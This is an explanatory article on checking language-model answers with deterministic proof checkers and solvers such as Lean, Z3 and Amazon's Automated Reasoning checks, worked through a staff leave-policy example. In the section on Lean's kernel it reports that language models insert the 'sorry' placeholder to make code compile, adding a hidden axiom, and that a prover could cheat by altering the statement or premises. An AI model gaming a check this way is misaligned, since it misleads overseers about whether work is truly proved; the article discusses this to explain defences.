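# Can deterministic proof rule out AI hallucinations, and what does it guarantee?

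## What does it mean to say that an AI answer has been proved?

A proved AI answer is one that a language model wrote and a conventional program checked against the rules of formal logic. The checker uses no training data or statistics, and it always returns the same result for the same input. In the strictest designs, the user sees the answer only if it passes the check. Several organisations now offer software like this, and some say it rules out hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models are known for.

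On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a foundational unsolved problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he published roughly 17 million lines of code, more than any human could digest, in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that can verify chains of logic. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops the language, said that it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. The same idea of checking logic by machine can be applied on a far smaller scale, to settle whether a company chatbot has told an employee the right number of days' leave.

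### Why fluency is no evidence

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model produces. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Three popular chatbots each gave a different, wrong title for his dissertation. Some hallucinations contradict the question itself. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word DEEPSEEK, which has one.

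Hallucinated answers can't be told apart from correct ones by their wording. A language model first learns from a huge body of text which strings of words are likely. Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a sentence with a wrong date has the same grammar and confident tone as the true sentence. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after this first stage of training.

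Their argument runs through a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Treat the model as having called a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above a set threshold, and test it on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least about twice the rate at which it missorts. Where facts have no pattern, missorting is unavoidable, and so are the errors. (A model that always replied "I don't know" would escape the bound, but it would also have failed to learn the language.)

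Later training could correct this, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

The problem remains even when the rules are written down. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) examines how language models handle policies, the rules that determine who may do what in a cloud system. The models explained the policies fluently but could not reason about their meaning precisely enough for the job, even when the specification was the model's own explanation.

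### A leave policy as formulas

Suppose a company gives 20 days' leave to staff who have at least 12 months' service and work at least 30 hours a week, and 10 days to everyone else. An employee who has 14 months' service and works 32 hours a week asks the company's chatbot how much leave she gets. A language model could reply "20 days" or "10 days" and give a plausible reason for either.

To make the question checkable, let $m$ stand for her months of service, $h$ for her weekly hours and $d$ for her days of leave. The policy becomes two rules:

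$$(m \ge 12 \land h \ge 30) \rightarrow d = 20$$

$$\lnot(m \ge 12 \land h \ge 30) \rightarrow d = 10$$

The sign $\land$ means "and", $\lnot$ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". Her own facts are $m = 14$ and $h = 32$, and the answer to check is $d = 20$. Each of these lines is a formal statement, a claim written in a language with rules so exact that a program can check a proof of it.

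The two rules form the specification, which formally states what somebody wants. A specification for software would list the properties that the program must have. The rules and her facts together are the premises, which a proof takes as given. In this proof, 14 is at least 12 and 32 is at least 30, so both parts of the first rule's condition are met, and the rule gives $d = 20$. None of these steps requires knowing what leave is.

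The same premises in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for logic that Amazon's product also uses in part, look like this:

```
(=> (and (>= tenureMonths 12) (>= weeklyHours 30))
    (= leaveDays 20))
(=> (not (and (>= tenureMonths 12) (>= weeklyHours 30)))
    (= leaveDays 10))
(= tenureMonths 14)
(= weeklyHours 32)
```

### From question to answer

Between the employee's message and the chatbot's reply, the work passes back and forth between a language model and ordinary software.

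| Step | In the leave example | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "I've been here 14 months and work 32 hours a week. How much leave do I get?" | The employee |
| Translation | $m = 14$, $h = 32$; proposed answer $d = 20$ | Language model |
| Premises | The two leave rules plus her two facts | Language model drafts the rules, a person reviews them |
| Proof search | The steps that lead to $d = 20$ | Language model or solver, depending on the system |
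| Check | Does $d = 20$ follow from the premises? | Conventional program, deterministic |
| Answer | "You are entitled to 20 days." | Usually a language model |

Researchers call the translation step autoformalization when a model carries it out. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) defines the goal of autoformalization as a formula that captures the intent of a sentence, which depends on context. Language models have made this practical, they write, but their output "carries no formal guarantees". A mismatch between the sentence and the formula is a translation error, and a small detail such as a unit of time can cause one. If the employee writes "two years" where the rule counts months, the translation has to convert that to 24. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises customers to spell out the conversion in the variable's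 description. Amazon's system has several models translate the same text independently and reports the share that agree as a confidence score.

The rules also need translating, but only once. AWS has a language model extract them from a document such as a staff handbook, and gives the customer a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from. (AWS uses "premises" only for the facts in the user's message, not for the rules.) In mathematics, the premises are axioms, usually along with a library of theorems already proved from them.

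How a system finds the proof depends on how hard the problem is. The leave policy needs only an SMT solver, such as the widely used Z3, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. Olympiad mathematics requires more invention. *Aristotle* (2025), the technical paper on a system from the start-up Harmonic, describes a language model that drafts a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, breaks it into lemmas (small intermediate results) and translates those into Lean. The model makes corrections based on Lean's error messages. A second component then searches for the missing proofs, one or more Lean commands at a time. If the target theorem is still unproved, the model revises the list of lemmas and the process repeats.

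Harmonic's team concedes that the drafts typically contain gaps and that some lemmas come out wrong in translation. That costs computing time. It does not by itself let a bad proof through, because the team counts a problem as solved only when the system has produced a complete Lean proof, with no steps left blank and no unsound axioms. By that standard Aristotle solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. (Geometry problems go to a separate solver outside Lean, but the team requires machine-verified solutions there as well.)

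The program that makes this decision is a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel does the final check. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI systems that reason about constraints, describes the arrangement as a proposer and a gatekeeper, and argues that the gatekeeper must be a conventional verifier. If a second language model judges the proof, it will sometimes accept a wrong one, so the assurance is again probabilistic.

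After the check, the result is put back into ordinary language. In Logic-LM, a research system that follows this pattern, a model translates the problem, a solver runs, and a further step interprets the result for the user. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) treats that last step as a separate weak point, because the sentence the user reads is distinct from the solver's verdict. Amazon's product mostly avoids this step because the chatbot writes its reply first, and the models then translate the question and reply together for the solver to check.

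So a language model usually handles the first and last steps, and only the steps between them are deterministic. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) therefore calls the resulting guarantee "powerful but conditional".

### Accepting, rejecting and abstaining

A checker is sound if it accepts only statements that follow from the premises, and complete if every statement that follows from the premises can be proved. Ruling out false answers depends on soundness, because a program that accepted everything would be complete but would let in every falsehood. Soundness alone does not make a checker useful, though, since a program that rejected everything would also be sound. If a checker is incomplete, the user misses some correct answers, which also happens when a search runs out of time before it finds a proof that exists.

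Suppose the employee forgets to mention her hours. The premises are now the two rules and $m = 14$. Neither $d = 20$ nor $d = 10$ follows from these, because she gets 20 days if she works 32 hours a week but 10 if she works 25. A sound checker cannot accept either answer, although one of them is certainly correct. The system should abstain by returning no answer or an explicit "not proved". Well-designed systems distinguish "not proved" from "false", which is a stronger verdict.

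Amazon's system returns VALID for the original question with the reply "20 days". For the reply "10 days", it returns INVALID and the rule that the reply breaks. If her hours are missing, it returns SATISFIABLE with one scenario in which the reply is true and another in which it is false, so the chatbot can ask her for the missing fact. It returns IMPOSSIBLE for a message that contradicts itself ("I'm full-time and also part-time"), and TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS when too few of the translating models agree on what the text means.

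Some researchers apply the same discipline to the translation itself. The checker in *FOL-Proof* (2026) compares a model's formula with readings that a conventional grammar derives from the sentence. It returns one verdict if an exhaustive search finds no match, and another, Abstain, if the check is inconclusive.

Kalai and colleagues describe how a model loses nothing by guessing on an ordinary test. A sound checker removes this incentive by withholding any answer that lacks a proof, so an unproved guess earns the same as abstaining, even if it happens to be correct.

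### What the makers claim

Harmonic, which Vlad Tenev of the brokerage Robinhood co-founded in 2023, makes the boldest claim. It launched Aristotle as a phone app on 28 July 2025, and in its press release Harmonic (2025) described the system as the only AI model designed from the start to be "hallucination-free". In a TechCrunch interview quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025), chief executive Tudor Achim limited the promise to the domains that Aristotle supports, which he described as quantitative reasoning. There, he said, "we actually do guarantee that there's no hallucinations". That November, in an interview for Reuters' *Robinhood CEO's math-focused AI startup Harmonic valued at $1.45 billion* (2025), he explained that the company can promise this because it requires its system to produce "reasoning as code instead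 of reasoning as English".

Aristotle checks a Lean proof of the formal version of a problem. In a guest article for VentureBeat, Dhyey Mavani writes that the system shows an answer only if Lean accepts the proof. The same month, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Harmonic had added support for plain English input alongside Lean. When a user writes in English, the system produces the formal statement. In October 2026, the company extended Aristotle to software written in C and chip designs in Verilog, as Soni reported in *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*.

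Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks test whether the claims in a chatbot's reply follow from rules that the customer has supplied, such as rules for approving mortgages, the example used in AWS's blog post *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). AWS's reference entry *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningValidFinding* defines a positive verdict as meaning that the claims are "definitively true and logically implied by the premises". When AWS released the checks to all customers on 6 August 2025, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs", which the blog post shortened to "up to 99% verification accuracy". AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the checks return findings but don't block replies, and that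 the customer's own software then sends the reply, rewrites it or asks the user a question.

QWED, an open-source project that Rahul Dass published in 2025, has the slogan "If it can't be verified, it doesn't ship." It treats the language model as an "untrusted translator" and passes its output to one of eight engines. The mathematics engine recalculates the answer with SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra. In the project's example, a model uses the simple interest formula to calculate the value of $100,000 after ten years at 5% compound interest and gets $150,000. The engine rejects this because the correct figure is $162,889.46. The logic engine uses the Z3 solver to look for contradictions. Others scan program code for security holes, validate database queries, run statistics in a sandbox, inspect the format of images and compare claims with source documents. The eighth sends the same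 question to several language models and compares their replies, which tests whether the models agree but does not logically prove the answer.

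## Why does a wrong proof fail the check?

Every promise of a proved answer rests on one conditional. If a sound checker accepts a proof $p$ of a statement $S$ from premises $T$, then $S$ follows from $T$:

$$\mathrm{check}(T, p, S) = \text{accept} \;\Longrightarrow\; T \models S$$

$T \models S$ means that $S$ holds in every situation where all of $T$ holds. In the leave example, $T$ consists of the two rules plus the employee's 14 months and 32 hours, and $S$ is $d = 20$.

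The formula does not depend on who wrote $p$. A checker receives the premises, the proof and the statement, but not the model's track record or confidence. A professor, a language model or a program that generates random text could submit the same proof and get the same result. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) conclude that the search for a proof can be "arbitrarily complex and unreliable" without weakening confidence in what the checker accepts.

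The model's reliability still determines how often the user gets an answer. Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, gave six freely downloadable models one attempt at each of 100 theorems from real projects in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Coq accepted 21 of the 600 proofs, or 3.5%. Gemma 4 produced 12 of the accepted proofs, and three models produced none. Many failures had little to do with logic. Qwen 3.5 left 98 of its 100 responses unfinished, and 93 of DeepSeek Coder's contained syntax errors. The low success rate does not make the 21 accepted proofs less trustworthy, and all of them passed again when the team rechecked them in a fresh installation.

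Suppose a proof has true premises and a false conclusion. Each line is either a premise or is presented as following from earlier lines by a named rule. Since the last line is false, there must be a first false line. It isn't a premise, and every line it relies on is true. A sound rule never leads from true lines to a false one, so this line misapplies its rule, and a checker that tests every line will reject it.

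The argument assumes that each line relies only on earlier lines and the agreed premises, so a checker must also test for this. *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates*, an article on proofs from SMT solvers, lists three defects: a step that misapplies its rule, a circular argument, and a proof that depends on an assumption outside the agreed premises.

### How Lean's kernel checks a proof

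Programming languages sort values into types. For example, 14 is a number and "leave" is text. Lean also treats statements as types. A proof of a statement is a term (an expression built from smaller expressions) whose type is that statement. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

The part of the leave policy that concerns this employee looks like this in Lean:

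```lean
theorem leave (m h d : Nat)
    (rule : m ≥ 12 ∧ h ≥ 30 → d = 20)
    (months : m ≥ 12) (hours : h ≥ 30) : d = 20 :=
  rule (And.intro months hours)
```

The first three lines state the theorem. They introduce three whole numbers and three premises, named `rule`, `months` and `hours`. The third line ends with the conclusion, `d = 20`. The last line is the proof.

The kernel works out the type of the proof, starting with its innermost parts. `And.intro` combines `months` and `hours` into a proof that both conditions hold. `rule` is a function that takes such a proof and returns a proof of `d = 20`, so the whole term has the type `d = 20`. The kernel then compares this type with the stated conclusion. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, identifies this comparison as the step that decides whether a proof is correct. The two types must be equal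 once the kernel has expanded definitions and done any calculations, even if they are written differently.

Suppose a model claims 25 days and submits the same proof. The term still has the type `d = 20`, which doesn't match the stated conclusion `d = 25`, so the check fails. A sound kernel would also reject any other proof of this conclusion, because the premises allow $d = 20$ and so $d = 25$ doesn't follow from them.

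A bad proof of a correct answer also fails. If the model claims 20 days but writes only `rule months`, it has left out the weekly hours. Lean rejects the term because `rule` needs a proof of both conditions and `months` proves only one. In practice, Lean's front end reports a mismatch like this before the term reaches the kernel. Confident comments around the proof don't affect the check because they never become part of the term.

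The fact that 14 is at least 12 also needs a proof, which Lean can produce by calculation, using the `decide` command. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives two examples of this command. Lean accepts `by decide` as a proof of `2 + 2 ≠ 5`, but for `1 ≠ 1` the command fails with a message that the proposition is false.

People and language models mostly write commands like `decide`, called tactics, which build the term. A faulty tactic can waste time or produce a bad term, but it cannot make the kernel accept one. This separation is the main idea behind the design. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, which documents a small teaching tool for proofs in arithmetic, describes a 2026 audit of its sister project, Lambda Lab, which had neglected this separation. Four defects together had let Lambda Lab announce a finished proof of a formula called Peirce's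 law when it had none. The software had relied on its proof-building component's own report of success. Peano Lab now checks the finished proof independently against the formula the user originally entered, and its developers test the checker with fake proofs, including one that zero equals one.

The check must use the original formula because a prover could also cheat by changing $S$ or $T$. Lean's placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof and adds a hidden axiom to the premises. Freer and Subramanian warn that language models insert it to get their code to compile. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the hidden one. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard axioms, and any other axiom on the list is an extra premise that somebody has to justify.

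### Aristotle

Harmonic's system can tolerate a lot of unreliable reasoning because its proof check is reliable. Its language model often gets lemmas wrong, so the system has to search for Lean proofs to find out which ones hold.

The search resembles how chess and Go programs look ahead. A position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a piece of Lean code. A large language model proposes moves and estimates how promising each position is. A goal needs only one successful move, so the program tries the most promising one first. That move may split the goal into several smaller goals. The program then works on the hardest of these, because the move is useless if any one of them can't be proved. It also tries to disprove each goal, which lets it abandon false lemmas early. If the theorem is still unproved after many attempts, Harmonic retrains the model on records of those attempts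 and starts again.

*Aristotle* solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Harmonic used a model with over 200 billion parameters and ran many copies of this process in parallel. Human contestants needed perfect scores on five problems for a gold medal. The other AI systems that reached gold-medal level also failed to solve the sixth problem, widely considered the hardest. Harmonic reported the result itself, but it also published the formal solutions, so outsiders can rerun the check.

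Harmonic's staff translated the six problem statements into formal language by hand. Where a problem asked for an unknown value, such as the constant 4 in Problem 3, a language model suggested candidates and Aristotle then had to prove one correct. The result therefore shows that Aristotle can prove hard statements, but not how well it translates questions. Harmonic's *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* uses the phrase "provable accuracy", which is fair for the five solutions if the staff translated the problems correctly.

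In Problem 4, which concerns infinite sequences of whole numbers, Aristotle's prose draft used "decreasing" for three different things: sequences that fall at every step, sequences that never rise, and sequences that fall at some point. Aristotle then inferred that a strictly decreasing sequence of positive whole numbers must eventually become constant, which is impossible for a sequence that falls at every step. A reader could easily miss this error. In Lean, the three meanings are different formulas, and a proof of one does not count as a proof of another. Aristotle kept the draft's main idea and fixed the error while writing the formal proof.

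The check applies equally to work by human experts. When Harmonic ran Aristotle on several chapters of a Lean-based analysis textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao, the system found four exercises that were false as written and gave a counterexample to each.

### Proof by refutation

An SMT solver instead proves a claim by searching for a situation in which all the premises are true and the claim is false. If no such situation exists, the claim follows from the premises. In symbols, $T \models S$ exactly when $T$ and $\lnot S$ cannot all hold at once.

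To test the answer of 20 days, the solver adds $d \neq 20$ to the premises. It then rewrites the first leave rule as a list of alternatives, where $\lor$ means "or":

$$m < 12 \;\lor\; h < 30 \;\lor\; d = 20$$

At least one of the three must hold, and the added assumption excludes the last. One component of the solver treats each comparison as true or false and tries the combinations, while another uses arithmetic to test whether each combination is possible. The solver tries $m < 12$, which contradicts $m = 14$, and then $h < 30$, which contradicts $h = 32$. No alternatives remain, so it returns `unsat` ("unsatisfiable"), which proves that she gets 20 days.

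For the answer of 25 days, the solver adds $d \neq 25$ instead. This time all the constraints can hold together, with $m = 14$, $h = 32$ and $d = 20$, so the solver returns `sat` and can supply these values as a counterexample.

A counterexample shows only that the answer doesn't follow from the premises. To find out whether 25 days is false, the solver has to run another query with $d = 25$ added to the premises.

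| Added to the premises | Solver's verdict | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| $d \neq 20$ | `unsat` | 20 days is proved |
| $d \neq 25$ | `sat`, with $d = 20$ | 25 days is not proved |
| $d = 25$ | `unsat` | 25 days is false |

The method is unreliable if the premises contradict each other, because nothing can satisfy them and the solver returns `unsat` whatever claim it is testing. A careful system therefore first checks that the premises are consistent.

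A person could do all this on paper for a three-variable leave policy, but the method becomes more useful when there are too many cases to test. *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates* gives an example from AWS, where a customer wants to ensure that nobody outside a private network can read certain files. The names in a request can be of any length, so the number of possible requests is practically infinite and tests can't cover them all. A solver can instead look for one request that the customer's policy allows and the security requirement forbids. If it returns `unsat`, no such request exists.

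### Why a certificate is better than a verdict

Anyone can confirm the `sat` verdict on 25 days by putting $d = 20$ into the formulas. But the solver returns only the word `unsat` for 20 days, so accepting that verdict means trusting the solver. Solvers are hard to trust without evidence because they consist of a few hundred thousand lines of heavily optimized code that changes often.

A certificate supplies the missing evidence. It is a stored proof that another program can recheck, and for the 20-day answer it could read as follows:

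1. Since $m = 14$, $m \ge 12$.
2. Since $h = 32$, $h \ge 30$.
3. From lines 1 and 2 and the first leave rule, $d = 20$.
4. This contradicts the assumption $d \neq 20$.

The solver had to search for these lines, but the checker only has to confirm that each one applies its rule correctly, so the checker can be a much simpler program. *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates* puts a typical checker at a few thousand lines of code and recommends formats in which checking time grows at most polynomially, and ideally linearly, with the certificate's length. If a bug makes the solver wrongly return `unsat`, the solver cannot produce a valid certificate, and a sound checker will reject whatever it does produce.

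Recording every step for a certificate slows a solver down, and some solvers record too little detail for a simple checker to follow. cvc5, the solver built by the article's team, reduces the slowdown by storing a sketch during the search and filling in only the steps that the final proof needs. Proof assistants such as Coq and Isabelle can recheck some of these certificates with their own kernels, but Alethe, the format designed for this purpose, doesn't yet cover every kind of constraint that solvers handle.

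In Lean, the proof term is itself a certificate. Users can export and check it with an independent kernel, such as nanoda, which is written in Rust. According to Lean (2026), a presentation on the language, disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

### What determinism adds

Because the checker is deterministic, a customer or regulator can repeat the check years later and get the same verdict without access to the model that wrote the proof. By contrast, a language model that finds a valid proof may never find it again, which is why Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, advise saving every valid proof.

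A deterministic check can still give a wrong verdict, because only soundness excludes false conclusions. Ryan and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word fragment, and nearly all of the proofs still failed.

A deterministic solver also repeats errors caused by mistakes in its input. Suppose another employee writes that she has worked at the company for two years, at 32 hours a week, and the translation records $m = 2$ instead of $m = 24$. She appears to have less than 12 months' service, so the second leave rule applies and the solver proves $d = 10$. It will prove this on every run, with a valid certificate each time, even though she is entitled to 20 days.

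A solver may not repeat a correct verdict if the conditions change. Solvers usually work under a time limit, so a problem that takes nine seconds on one computer may exceed a ten-second limit on a slower one. The solver then returns "unknown". A timeout can't turn a wrong answer into a proved one as long as the system treats "unknown" as not proved. A stored certificate mostly avoids the problem because it can be checked without repeating the search.

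Software updates can also break a proof, for instance when a library renames a theorem that the proof uses. Ryan and colleagues therefore fixed the exact version of every component, including Coq 8.18, and recorded digital fingerprints of the prompts and settings so that any change could be detected. Updates can also change what an audit shows. Lean can speed up a large calculation by running it as compiled code outside the kernel. Up to version 4.28.0, `#print axioms` listed the same axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, for every proof that relied on this. According to The Lean Language Reference, the standard commands for this have added a separate axiom for each calculation since version 4.29.0. An auditor who searches only for the old name would miss the new axioms.

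### Why not ask a second model?

Having another language model judge the proof takes less work, but a judge that is accurate on average may still be wrong about a particular proof. *Position* illustrates this with Sudoku. SATNet, a neural network trained on the puzzle, solved 98.3% of grids like those in its training data, but only 3.2% when the grids had fewer digits filled in. A newer network, AKOrN, generated 4,096 candidate solutions per puzzle and chose among them by a form of voting, but still broke the rules in about 10.5% of puzzles. A conventional program can check a completed grid almost instantly and without error.

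A judge's mistakes also matter more when the prover is weak. Let $r$ be the share of submitted proofs that are correct and $f$ the share of wrong proofs that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts every correct proof, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-r)f}{r + (1-r)f}$$

At the Coq experiment's success rate of 3.5%, 21 of 600 proofs would be correct. A judge that accepted every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones would approve those 21 and about 29 wrong ones, so more than half of the proofs it approved would be wrong. A real judge would easily spot many of that experiment's failures, such as the truncated responses. A sound checker accepts no wrong proofs ($f = 0$), so none of the proofs it approves are wrong, however small the success rate $r$ is.

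Retries increase the advantage of a sound checker over a fallible judge. If each wrong proof has an independent 5% chance of getting past the judge, the chance that at least one of 20 gets past is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A sound checker rejects a wrong proof however many times it is submitted, so Aristotle can safely make an enormous number of attempts.

Le Duc and Liberti combined both kinds of check. One copy of GPT-5 wrote proofs and another looked for errors, repeating this until the second copy accepted a proof or the rounds ran out. The first copy then translated the proof into Lean, a person compared the formal premises and conclusion with the original theorem, and Lean checked the rest. The paper reports solutions to five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems and to almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. But Le Duc and Liberti did not treat the second copy's approval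 as sufficient. The paper opens with a notice, dated 7 November 2025, that none of the proofs "should be taken as correct" for the moment, because the formal and human checks were taking longer than expected.

They also point out that the guarantee covers the Lean proof, not the prose version. The prose may contain a mistake that the formal proof avoids, as Aristotle's did on Problem 4, so a user who reads only the prose could be reading a flawed argument.

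A model judge can assess ordinary prose, including answers that nobody knows how to formalize, whereas a proof checker can't be used until someone has written the question as a formal statement.

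## Which domains can be supported, and what happens outside them?

A proof checker needs a statement $S$, premises $T$ and a proof $p$. A system supports a domain if it can supply all three for the questions that people ask there, which gives three conditions:

1. Expression: somebody can write the claim as a formal statement.
2. Premises: the people who rely on the answer agree on what to take as given, and the system has it in formal form.
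3. Proof: the system can find a proof and check it with the time and computing power available.

The question about the employee's leave meets all the conditions. If she asks whether her manager will resent a long holiday, the expression condition fails, because nobody knows how to express resentment as a formula. If she asks how much leave she will get in five years, the premises are missing, because the company hasn't written those rules yet. The proof condition is the usual obstacle in mathematics, but a leave policy is too simple for it to cause trouble.

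### From arithmetic to current events

| Domain | A question that works | A hard case | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | What is $997 \times 998 \times 999$? | Does this equation have a whole-number solution? | Proof |
| Formal mathematics | Is this textbook theorem correct? | Is this famous conjecture true? | Proof |
| Program properties | Can this short function return a negative number? | Does this large program always stop? | Proof |
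| Written policies | How many days' leave does she get? | Did she give "reasonable" notice? | Expression |
| Database queries | Does this query use only columns that exist? | Do these two queries agree on every possible database? | Proof |
| History | What date does this archive give? | Which of two conflicting dates is right? | Premises |
| Medicine | Is this dose above the limit in the hospital's table? | Will this treatment help this patient? | Premises |
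| Current events | What did the register show at noon? | What is happening now? | Premises |

Numerical calculation easily meets the conditions, but a question asked in words can leave out a premise, such as how often a bank adds interest. In the earlier compound-interest example, the total of $162,889.46 assumes that the bank adds interest once a year. If the bank adds it monthly, the total is $164,700.95.

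Checking examples is also not enough to prove an algebraic identity. The formulas $x$ and $x + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ agree when $x$ is 1, 2 or 3, but at $x = 4$ they give 4 and 10. Since version 5.1.0, QWED's mathematics engine has blocked identities supported only by agreement on sample values, according to the release notes in devops-actions' *QWED Protocol Verification* (2026).

Formal mathematics has the most widely agreed premises of any domain, since most mathematicians accept the same few axioms. Finding a proof is harder. The AI system Aristotle never found one for the sixth Olympiad problem, and some conjectures have been open for centuries. Stating a theorem in Lean can also take a lot of work, because someone must first define every object in it.

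Programs are already written in a formal language, and the premises are the source code and that language's rules. "This function never returns a negative number" is easy to write as a formula, whereas "this app is pleasant to use" isn't. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Tools can still settle many individual cases. One of QWED's engines uses CrossHair, which searches Python code for counterexamples. The engine never reports a proof, even if the search finds nothing, because it may have missed a counterexample. The project also warns that code may be unsafe even if its security scanner finds no known dangerous pattern.

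Written policies suit formal checking because an organisation has the authority to set its own premises. A policy that relies on judgement, as in "reasonable notice", can't be expressed in logic unless the organisation replaces the phrase with a number of days. AWS limits each source document to 5 MB and 50,000 characters, although customers can split longer ones. It also warns that nested conditions and contradictory statements may not convert cleanly into logic. A person needs to review the result, because models often change a policy's meaning, as they did when Vatsa and colleagues had them rebuild 587 access policies.

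With database commands, it matters which claim the system is checking. The command `DELETE FROM users WHERE id = 1 OR 1 = 1` appears to delete one user, but it deletes everyone because 1 always equals 1. QWED labels this command both VERIFIED and BLOCKED. VERIFIED means that the engine has reached a definite verdict, here that the command is destructive, and BLOCKED means that the software must not run it. Neither label indicates whether the command matches the user's request. To check that, the system would need a formal statement of what the user wanted.

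Claims in history, medicine and current events are often easy to express formally. For example, "The treaty dates from 1842" becomes $y = 1842$. But these fields lack a set of premises that everyone accepts, because archives can give different years for the same treaty. A claim that the treaty caused a war also can't be expressed formally, because historians have no agreed formal definition of a cause.

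Some medical questions can be supported. QWED's older documentation lists "drug interaction checking" and "diagnosis verification" together as uses in healthcare, but they are different tasks. A program can look up two drugs in an agreed table of interactions. A diagnosis depends on incomplete observations and on studies that usually give probabilities, so the premises may support several diagnoses without proving any of them.

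A system can often make a narrower claim instead, such as "the hospital's table gives a limit of 40 mg" or "the register listed her as a director at noon". It can prove such a claim from the record, but the proof doesn't show that the record is right.

### Incompleteness and undecidability

Two results from the 1930s limit what formal systems can answer, even with unlimited computing power. Neither makes an accepted proof less reliable.

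If premises $T$ are consistent, include basic arithmetic and have axioms that a program can list, then there is a statement about whole numbers that $T$ can neither prove nor disprove. This is Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, in the stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936.

Gödel's construction uses the fact that proofs are strings of symbols, so numbers can encode them and arithmetic can describe them. He built a statement $G$ that is equivalent, given $T$, to "there is no proof of $G$ from $T$". Suppose that there were a proof of $G$. A checker could confirm it, and since $T$ includes enough arithmetic to repeat the checker's calculation, $T$ would prove that a proof of $G$ exists. But $T$ would also prove $G$, and therefore that no such proof exists. A consistent $T$ can't prove both, so there is no proof of $G$. That is what $G$ expresses, so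 $G$ is true of the ordinary whole numbers. (To show that $T$ can't disprove its chosen statement either, Rosser used a slightly different one.)

A user who asks about $G$ therefore gets no answer, although $G$ is true. The developers could add $G$ to the premises, but the theorem would then apply to the enlarged set and give another unprovable statement. The premises will always have gaps, but a gap doesn't let the checker accept anything false.

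The word "incompleteness" is confusing here because Gödel had already shown that first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", is complete, meaning that everything that follows from the premises has a proof. The two theorems are compatible because $G$ doesn't follow from $T$. Besides the ordinary numbers, first-order axioms for arithmetic also describe number systems with extra elements, and $G$ is false in some of these.

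The other result, which Alonzo Church and Turing proved independently in 1936, is that first-order logic is undecidable. This means no program can take any premises and any statement and always determine, in finite time, whether the statement follows. A program can generate every possible proof in order of length and check each one, so if the statement follows, it will eventually find a proof. If the statement doesn't follow, the program may run forever, and its users may have no way of knowing whether more time would help. In practice they set a time limit, and the system abstains when time runs out.

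Developers can avoid this problem by using a less expressive language. The leave policy only compares whole numbers with constants and joins the comparisons with "and", "not" and "if". A solver can always settle such questions in principle, though large ones may take too long. That guarantee is lost if a policy multiplies unknown whole numbers together, because no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970. Even a single equation can be very hard to settle. Nobody knew whether three whole-number cubes could add up to 42 until Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found an example in 2019. Finding it took an enormous computer search, though checking the three numbers takes a fraction of a second.

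### What Amazon's checks leave out

Amazon's checks can run into this limit. AWS warns that rules with non-linear arithmetic, such as exponents or irrational numbers, may make the check time out or return TOO_COMPLEX. For example, a rule that multiplies a salary by 1.05 is linear, but one that raises 1.05 to the power of an employee's years of service is non-linear because the unknown is in the exponent.

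Even a VALID result covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the system may find the claim valid.

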